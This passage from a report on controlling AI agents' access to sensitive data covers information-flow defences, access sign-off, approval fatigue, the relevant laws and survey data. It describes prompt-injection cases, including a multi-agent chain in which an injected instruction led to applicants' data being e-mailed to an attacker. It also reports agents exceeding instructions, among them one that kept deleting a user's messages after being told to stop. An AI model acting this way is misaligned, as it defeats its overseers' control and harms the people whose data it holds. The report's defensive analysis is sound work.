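2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model whether the customer reports a damaged item. The quarantined model reads the e-mail but has no tools, and it must answer yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer. It is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, too little for an injected instruction, so the company's policy may allow the agent to act on it.
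4. The planning model requests the refund, taking the amount from the trusted order record. The software checks the labels and makes the call.

The design limits what the e-mail can make the agent do, but it does not check whether the e-mail is true, so a dishonest customer can still claim that an intact kettle arrived cracked. It also tracks only direct flows of data. If the agent contacts a medical supplier only for customers with a certain illness, an observer can infer the illness from the contact alone.

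### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into which attackers' instructions can be inserted. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, excluding misjudged cases. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. When FIDES hid the text but ran without the checks, 21 injections succeeded because the planning model opened the hidden variables.

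The security measures greatly reduced the useful work the agents did. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

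Average completion, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, falls from about 82% for the unprotected agent to about 52% for FIDES. Some of the failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. Using o1, a stronger model, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

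The perfect security score also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues labeled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its fields before it knows which ones attackers will use.

### Later designs

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and others from the Microsoft group, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Real agents often stop for a person's approval before consequential actions, but the benchmark lets the unprotected agent proceed as if someone had approved everything. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that each agent completed without any step that needed approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and policies,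 so that it could avoid plans that the checks would block.

PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With another model, o4-mini, this design cut human interventions from 36.8 to 19.2 across the benchmark, though the completion rate was slightly lower (73.2%, against 75.7% for FIDES). But each decision is riskier, because a person who misses a hidden instruction in the e-mail has cleared the agent to act on it.

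Both systems check calls to tools with predictable effects, such as sending an e-mail. Many agents also use a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and a single command can start other programs that read files and contact servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to shell commands. Its software monitors which files and servers each command uses, holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and stops unsafe network requests before they leave. It also stores labels with the files, so the restrictions still apply in later sessions.

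The FLOWSH evaluation used 17 office tasks, each run three times with a recent model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In the attack tests, the attacker was assumed to control everything the model wrote after reading an injected instruction, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists. With no human approvals, none of 40 attacks succeeded against FLOWSH, while all 51 succeeded against an agent with no effective restrictions. FLOWSH completed 30 of the 51 ordinary runs, and the unrestricted agent completed 48.

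Nearly all of the lost work came from tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data. FLOWSH completed all 24 runs whose inputs were either entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted with confidential inputs. This fits Willison's argument, but it is partly a result of the policy's design, which allows a network request whenever the inputs are trusted or the recipient may read them. The result is still discouraging for companies, because more than half of the tasks needed this dangerous combination. When a person could approve the blocked steps, FLOWSH completed 21 of the 27, but the experiment assumed that the approver never made a mistake.

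A simpler option is a conventional sandbox that blocks changes to critical files and limits network access to commonly used sites. In the same test without approvals, it completed 39 of 51 runs and let 3 of 39 attacks through. A company might reasonably prefer this sandbox for public data, but it would be a poor choice for payroll because an attacker can keep trying until one attack works. FLOWSH also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer than they did with the unrestricted agent.

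Information-flow protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied CaMeL, a design related to FIDES in which the planning model writes a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted data. They asked three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an instruction to send the details to an outside address as well. The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as trusted and e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

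Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that untrusted text is still treated as untrusted when it arrives. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels added. On a second benchmark, made up of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing any data and could not add a step when the data showed that one was needed. CaMeL would therefore suit the refund agent much better than the research agent looking into kitchen appliances,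 whose next step depends on what it has just found.

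## Human sign-off before access is granted

Narrow tokens, column rules and information-flow labels enforce decisions about access, but somebody has to make those decisions, such as letting the refund agent see purchase dates but not dates of birth. A sign-off on a grant is a person's approval of an agent's access, given before the work starts.

### What "human oversight" can mean

Suppose the retailer adopts the policy "no access to sensitive data without human oversight". KPMG asks executives about this kind of safeguard, and companies with very different practices could all honestly say they have it.

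Human sign-off can mean that the head of customer service signs a form letting the refund agent read orders and charges for 90 days, and the agent then works alone. At 50 tickets an hour, day and night, that sign-off covers up to 108,000 tickets. The manager has considered the kind of data but will never see most of the records the agent opens.

The policy could also mean approving each use, with a clerk signing off on every record before the agent opens it. At the same pace, the clerk must make a decision every 72 seconds. The clerk may notice that the agent has requested somebody else's order while handling a ticket about a kettle, which the manager who signed the form could not have foreseen.

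An agent may read whatever its token permits and draft a reply, which a clerk checks before it goes out. This check can stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another, but by then the agent has already read the address, which may be in the company's logs or on the servers of the firm that runs the model.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend three forms of human control: mandatory approval of decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt the agent, and later audits with a way to reverse its actions. A policy that mentions only "human oversight" does not commit the retailer to any specific one of them.

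### The grant process

A sound process starts with a request that is specific enough for someone to refuse part of it. For the refund agent, it might read:

- **Purpose:** refund customers whose goods arrived damaged.
- **Data:** the purchase date, price and charge reference for the order on the current ticket.
- **Operations:** read the order, read the charge, create a refund of up to €200.
- **Duration:** 90 days.

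An approver could agree to a request for "Stripe access for customer service" without learning that the token gives access to every customer's charges. The six agencies give two examples of access that is too broad: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

The data's owner, the manager responsible for a set of records, decides whether an agent can have access to them. This is often a different person from the agent's owner. If the finance director is responsible for payment records and the head of customer service for order records, the refund agent needs approval from both. These managers know what the records contain and what the company has promised its customers about them.

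Data owners are less likely than security staff to know whether a connector leaks. Security staff should therefore check separately which identity and credentials the agent will use, who can give it text to read, and where it can send data. They should also test the token, for instance by trying to open another customer's order with it. Otherwise a finance director may approve narrow access while a developer issues a token that allows more, with no control to enforce the approved limits.

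The authorisation server can then issue a token for each ticket within the approved limits without a person's involvement. People therefore rarely need to approve limits, and can spend an hour on each decision.

Access should end on the stated date unless the data's owner renews it. Before renewing, the owner should compare what the agent was allowed to do with what it did. If no refund in 90 days exceeded €80, the €200 limit can be lowered. A review achieves little if a manager scrolls through 300 permissions and clicks "keep", because long lists tire reviewers just as frequent requests tire people who approve single uses.

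When the project ends, somebody has to revoke the tokens, including refresh tokens, delete any API keys, disconnect the data sources and switch off whatever starts the agent. Deleting the agent alone may leave its keys working. This seems to be the stage that companies most often lack. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security commissioned, found that 68% of organisations reported reviewing permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security sells tools for managing software identities, so it gains from such a result, but respondents had little reason to understate their own safeguards.

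### Separating the requester from the approver

The person who requests access should not approve it. A developer building a refund agent has a launch date to meet, and broad access makes the agent fail less often in testing, but customers would bear much of the harm from a leak. A second person with no stake in the launch is more likely to ask why the agent needs dates of birth. Requiring a second person also hinders fraud, because an employee who wanted to copy the customer list through an agent would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly recommended in 1975 a lock that needs two keys held by different people.

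Requiring two signatures doesn't guarantee an independent review, because the approver may report to the requester or run the department that built the agent. The latter could be common, since chief information and technology officers approve 54.5% of deployments and security chiefs hold the authority in only 15.8% of organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*.

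An agent can also undermine the separation. If the finance director runs an assistant under her own login, the assistant may be able to open the approval page and approve a request in her name, perhaps following instructions in an e-mail. The approval system should therefore require something the assistant cannot use, such as a physical security key. The six agencies also advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

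Emergencies need an exception to this process. Suppose a retailer's payment system charges thousands of customers twice on a Saturday night. The retailer wants an agent to find them all, but the finance director, who would normally approve the access, is on a plane. Companies usually handle this with a "break-glass" procedure. They decide in advance who may grant emergency access, to which data and for how long. The system alerts the data's owner at once, records everything the agent does and withdraws the access automatically. The owner reviews the grant on the next working day.

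A time limit alone is too weak a control on an agent's emergency access. A clerk with four hours of access might open a few hundred records, while an agent reading ten a second could open 144,000. An emergency grant should also cap the number of records or hide the fields that the repair doesn't require. If staff use emergency access every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow.

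### What the approver must know

The agencies advise organisations to use a component only if its owner fully understands it and accepts its risks, including its external effects and any processes it may set off. No owner could meet this standard, applied literally, for an agent that chooses its own steps.

An approver can, however, understand the limits around the agent. The finance director needs to know the most that the agent could read, change and send if an attacker controlled it for an hour, and whether the company could undo the result. She doesn't need to predict how the model will handle a rude e-mail. With single-order tokens, the agent could read at most 50 customers' records and issue 50 refunds of up to €200 each, or €10,000 in total. With a shared key, it might read 2,000,000 records. A manager can accept or refuse those amounts. An assurance that the agent "only looks at what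 it needs" describes what the developer expects but gives her no limit to approve.

A sign-off based on these facts is valid only while they remain true. Suppose a developer gives the refund agent a web-browsing tool two months after the approval so it can check parcel locations. The agent's permissions on customer data have not changed, so a system that monitors only permissions would not raise an alert. But the agent can now include a customer's address in a request to an outside website, a risk neither data owner considered.

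Tool misuse can also be hard to spot. In a hypothetical case from the agencies, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool that a purchasing agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks that they remain secure. Software outside the agent should block calls to any other tool or version. Sending every small update back to the finance director would be wasteful, so a company might let security staff clear updates that add no functions. A tool that can reach new data, take a new kind of action or contact a new destination should require a fresh sign-off.

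Passing work to a second agent is harder to catch. Suppose the finance director refused to let the refund agent see customers' full payment histories, but the company also has a fraud agent that can read them. The refund agent asks the fraud agent whether a customer has disputed other charges, and gets back a list of five years of purchases. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that the first agent receives output produced with the second agent's permissions, although no permission has passed between them. Rules on delegated authority may miss this because the fraud agent used its own authority.

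This is the confused deputy problem again, with an agent in place of the compiler. One remedy is to require the refund agent to list the fraud agent as a separate tool in its access request. The finance director can then approve a yes-or-no answer about fraud but deny access to the purchase history. The fraud agent's software must also check who is asking, because its own permission to read the history does not extend to everyone who sends it a request.

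### Abandoned pilots and the Arrakis study

Even after a careful sign-off, an agent can keep its access longer than it needs it. Suppose the retailer tries out an agent that predicts returns, gives it access to two years of orders, and loses interest after a month. The developers move to another project, and the agent keeps its access without anyone deciding that it should. Cequence, a security firm that ran a survey with KPMG, reports that companies have paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many of them with working credentials. An expiry date handles this case better than a review, because access ends even if everyone forgets about it.

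In October 2026, Arrakis Security published a study of thousands of agents in its customers' live systems, covering twelve weeks. Pogorelec reports that 76% of the agents still enabled had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180, and that the dormant agents kept their credentials and connections. Arrakis used system records to count the days since each agent's last run, so the results do not depend on what managers knew or were willing to admit.

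The figures also come from one security company's customers, who may not resemble other companies. The percentages count agents, so a few customers with hundreds of forgotten agents could account for much of the total. The headline of the company's press release on Hackread, *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), omits these limits. A dormant agent also isn't always abandoned, since one that prepares a quarterly report sits idle for more than 60 days before each run. The 180-day figure is the better guide to abandonment, though it will still include some agents with a yearly task.

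About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the organisation through an unsigned webhook. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when a message arrives, and without a signature the program can't verify the sender. Since 76% of enabled agents were dormant, roughly one in five of all enabled agents was both dormant and open to being started by an outsider. The outsider wouldn't necessarily control what the agent did, but the agent would run with its old access, probably with nobody watching.

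Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired. About 70% of agents had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, but that class includes marketing platforms and AI services, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents could read customer or health records.

Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". This is plausible, but the date an agent last ran cannot show whether anyone was responsible for it. A company can test the explanation by listing its idle agents and trying to name an owner for each. It should disable them before deleting them, in case one is still needed for an infrequent task such as producing the annual accounts.

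### What the law requires

None of the main data-protection and AI laws in the European Union and the United States has a general rule that a person must approve an AI agent's access to data in advance. They limit how much access a company may allow, or require people to oversee certain systems while they run.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the retailer if it sells to customers in the EU. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. Article 25 applies the same rule to default settings, including how accessible the data is, and Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Letting a refund agent read two million customers' records to answer one customer is hard to justify under these articles, even if a person approved the access. A narrow grant could comply even if software approved it automatically.

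A written sign-off is useful under the GDPR because a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, but the assessment examines a whole activity and need not end with a named person approving an agent's permissions.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and firms that handle patient data for them. It does not cover the retailer, even if a customer sends the retailer a hospital letter. Under HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule, an organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit access to staff who need it for their roles, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Minimum Necessary*. The organisation must work out which groups of staff need which categories of information,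 but it can do this by role, without a separate decision for each person or agent.

The rule does not cover disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, or disclosures to the patient, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. It is stricter about unusual disclosures to outsiders: the organisation must review each request individually against set criteria. This review is more like approving a particular use of data than signing off on a grant of access.

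HIPAA's Security Rule comes closest to requiring a process for granting access. Organisations must have procedures for authorising access to electronic health records, and their systems must admit only people and software with access rights, so an AI agent in a hospital needs some form of authorisation. The organisation chooses the procedure, which could be a manager's signature or a standing policy that software applies. The rule also requires a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency.

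The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but its article on oversight does not mention approving a system's access to data. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article's only requirement for advance confirmation applies to the output of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

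Companies that use high-risk systems must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They remain free to decide how to organise this under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

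Handling sensitive data does not by itself make a system high-risk. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under the Act's oversight rules. The refund agent and a payroll agent that only sends out payslips probably would not, even though the payroll agent reads every salary in the company.

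Official guidance is more direct than any of these laws. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants a person to be accountable for the access an agent receives, with roles settled before the agent connects to real data. CyberMaterial's *NCSC Releases Agentic AI Security* lists "who approves its access permissions" among the things to decide before deployment. The guidance is not binding, but after a leak, a regulator enforcing the GDPR could still ask the retailer who decided the agent needed the data, and why.

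## Human approval of single uses and its limits

A person approves or refuses individual uses while the agent is working, and the software around the model holds requests until the person decides. When the model writes a call to open order 48213, for example, the software shows the requested action to a clerk and waits. It sends the call only if the clerk approves. If the clerk refuses, the software reports the refusal to the model, which can try another way.

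The software has to enforce the pause for approval because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Which requests reach a person

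The simplest rule is to require human approval for every request. A company can also require approval only for requests above a set risk threshold, or let the agent work and review a sample of its actions afterwards.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes when Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks for the user's input. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can reverse. A second model, called a classifier, checks all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

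Like Stripe's confirmation rules, this threshold lets the agent read without asking for approval. That is reasonable for most source code, but not for a folder of payroll spreadsheets. A threshold meant to protect sensitive data has to depend on what the records contain and how many the agent requests, as well as on whether the agent changes anything.

Reviewing samples takes the least time and is suited to catching repeated faults. Suppose a clerk checks a random 15 of the day's 300 record lookups. If 20 of the 300 were improper, the clerk has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one was improper, the chance is 5%, and even if the clerk finds it, the agent has already read the record. Sampling also requires a log of the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, of whom only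 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

Yan compared three ways of asking users for approval in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had escalated. The last group set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

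| Design | Questions per person | Excess actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Ask when a model escalates | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Follow the person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The threshold led the model to escalate all seven excess actions, but people approved them 46% of the time. Asking fewer questions saved time but did not make people refuse more often, though 18 questions may be too few to tire anyone. The standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was waiting. People approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in the standing-rules group.

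Many companies have already stopped requiring a person to approve each use. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a survey in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The question also covered older kinds of automation, and the answers reflect what managers believe their systems do.

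### What the reviewer can see

Approval protects data only if the reviewer sees the relevant facts, has time to consider them, can judge them and is willing to refuse.

An approval request that reads "Open order 48213" omits the most important fact, that the order belongs to someone other than the customer who wrote in. Coding agents' approval prompts have the same weakness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, cites a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents.

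Better displays should help, and some evidence suggests they do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which list changes line by line, were less likely to approve access to secrets or customer data without a close look. However, careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to check access requests closely.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Compared with the existing screen, it helped the 12 participants find errors in the agent's answers faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure has little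 reason to check again.

### How much time approval takes

If the refund agent handles 50 tickets an hour for six hours a day, with one request per ticket, a clerk has 300 requests to review. At 20 seconds each, that takes 100 minutes a day, which is tedious but possible.

If the retailer then runs ten such agents, reviewing their 3,000 requests takes 1,000 minutes, which is more than two full working days. A clerk who still has only 100 minutes can give each request two seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

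Twenty seconds is an assumption, and people may be faster. Yan's participants who reviewed every action took about eight seconds on each, reading short descriptions in plain language. At that pace, 3,000 requests would take about six and a half hours, but those participants let through 40% of the excess actions.

Narrower permissions reduce approval requests because nobody has to ask about access that is already safe. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%. The same cut would leave the retailer with 480 of its 3,000 requests, or 160 minutes of reviewing.

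The retailer could probably improve on this with single-order tokens, which would spare the clerk from approving access to each order. Suppose the clerk then has to approve only refunds above €50, which come up in one ticket out of fifty. For 3,000 tickets, that means 60 approvals, and a clerk with 100 minutes can spend 100 seconds on each. This works only if the limits are right, because a token that allows too much access will do so without anyone's approval.

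### Whether the reviewer can judge

A reviewer who has the facts and enough time may still miss a problem. The best measurements of this come from people checking code written by agents. They are reviewing output rather than approving access, but both tasks require someone to spot what is wrong with plausible work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In 71 tasks, the faulty code passed the visible checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of these tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

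Skill seemed to matter, as self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the fault, so the difference doesn't show that checking for longer would have caught the other faults.

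Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers become alert after an obvious failure and soon relax again.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, may explain part of this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI makes the problem worse, because people who no longer do a task lose the skill they need to check it. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Still, a clerk at the retailer who has not processed a refund for two years may not know which records a refund requires.

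### Whether the reviewer will refuse

The reflexive clicking that NIST warns about is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts. An earlier post from the company reported 93%.

The same article describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

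This result may be overstated. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the figures while making the classifier the default for most of its plans. The testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have clicked through them quickly from the start. But even if people at work rejected such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

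Many users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions more than 40%. Wu and colleagues note that the experienced users in that study also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them were probably watching the agent instead of approving each action. Watching may be enough when the agent changes code that a developer can restore, but it is less useful once the agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger.

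Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that when the products offer an alternative to repeated permission requests, it is often only a model that approves requests automatically. Users may have little or no control over how that model decides.

People seem warier about sensitive data, at least by their own account. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, while 36% did so for using the internet or connected tools and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data.

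The limits people set beforehand poorly predict what they approve when an agent asks. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant read bank transactions, and 12 let it read private messages, although neither was part of the task. Participants who wrote their own rules approved 24 of the assistant's 56 requests to do something they had earlier said it should never do. No real accounts were at risk, so participants may have approved more than they would have with their own accounts.

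Telling staff about past incidents may not be enough to make them review agents' actions closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to awareness training as a remedy, though it doesn't mean that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

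### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone cannot establish that. Suppose 9 of the clerk's 300 daily requests are improper. The clerk would approve 97% by studying every request and refusing exactly those nine, but also by refusing nine at random, which would probably let all nine improper ones through.

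Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they do object when they have something substantial to read. But a user may reject a sound plan just to refine it, whereas most single commands are routine and deserve approval. Wu and colleagues likewise treat approval without close review as a habit that can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

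The planted commands are much better evidence, because everyone should have refused them. A company can use the same method. The retailer, for example, could occasionally show its clerks a fake request to open an order unrelated to the ticket and count the refusals, after making sure that the software blocks the request whatever they answer.

### Rare, grave and irreversible steps

Defenders of approval can reply that most of these failures come from asking too often, and that approval still suits steps that are rare, serious and irreversible. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. In the same article that reports how badly its testers did, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

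The classifier's errors support the recommendation. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, a mistake the user is well placed to correct.

Making approval requests rare won't be enough, however, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired. Serious requests also need to look different from routine ones and go to someone who knows the data. If an agent proposes to send the customer list to an outside analyst, the data's owner should see that 2,000,000 names and addresses will leave the company and that the company can't get them back, and she should have until the next day to answer.

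For steps that the company can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. This could suit a change to a delivery date, but it would be a bad choice for sharing the customer list, because the data would go out if the owner was away from her desk.

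## KPMG's survey question on sensitive data and human oversight

Every quarter, KPMG's US firm asks leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue how they are managing the risks of AI agents. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 60% of respondents chose the answer "We are not allowing AI agents access to sensitive data without human oversight", according to KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026). The survey doesn't establish that 60% of large companies restrict their agents' access, or that 40% do not.

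### What the question measures

KPMG (2025) published the wording of the question with its results for the first quarter of 2025. The question asked leaders which answers best described the measures their organisation was "putting in place" for AI agents "in the next 6 to 12 months". A company could choose the sensitive-data answer whether its systems already blocked agents' access to such data or it only planned to buy software that would. Respondents could evidently choose several answers, because the percentages KPMG reported for four answers in the third quarter of 2025 add up to 240%.

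Later descriptions of the results tend to omit the reference to the future. KPMG's online archive of past results, *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), describes the measures as "being considered", but the fourth-quarter press release states that 60% "restrict" access. The question had probably not changed, since KPMG (2026) still used the phrase "in the next 6-12 months" when it published sector results from the same period. The trade news site CIO Dive reported the third-quarter figure as a rise in leaders "limiting agent access to sensitive data". Anyone who read only the article or the press release would reasonably assume that the figure counted controls already in place.

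The table shows the percentages of respondents who chose the sensitive-data answer, who chose output review, and whose organisations had deployed agents. A dash means that neither KPMG's deck nor its press release for the quarter gives a figure.

| Quarter | Sensitive-data answer | Output review | Agents deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 31 | – | 12 |
| Q1 2025 | 52 | 22 | 11 |
| Q2 2025 | 45 | 25 | 33 |
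| Q3 2025 | 63 | 42 | 42 |
| Q4 2025 | 60 | – | 26 |
| Q1 2026 | – | 57 | 54 |
| Q2 2026 | – | 52 | 53 |

### How much of the movement could be chance

A survey of 130 people would give a slightly different result each time it was repeated, even if nothing changed at the companies. If KPMG had drawn its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* respondents would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the fourth-quarter result, this is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/130), or about 8 percentage points, so the true share could then plausibly be between 52% and 68%.

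The margin for a change between two quarters is wider, because both figures contain error. With 130 respondents each time, it is about 12 points:

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The 18-point rise from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 63% in the third is more than chance would normally produce. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) gives no sample size for the second quarter, so this assumes 130 for that quarter too. The fall from 63% to 60% is well within the margin of error, as are the earlier fall from 52% to 45% and the net rise from 52% to 60% between the first and last quarters of 2025. The initial jump from 31% to 52% exceeds the margin, even though KPMG (2025) surveyed only 100 leaders in the last quarter of 2024.

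These margins account only for chance variation in who was sampled. KPMG doesn't describe in its releases how it finds respondents. If leaders who are keen on AI are more willing to take part, the results will be biased in the same direction every quarter, and a larger sample would not correct this.

The 18-point rise is therefore probably a real change in how people answered, but it may have little to do with sensitive data. The third-quarter deck, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), shows that all four reported answers rose by similar amounts:

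- Buying agents from trusted technology providers rose from 55% to 74%.
- Restricting access to sensitive data rose from 45% to 63%.
- Requiring a human in the loop, because leaders were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents, rose from 45% to 61%.
- Output review rose from 25% to 42%.

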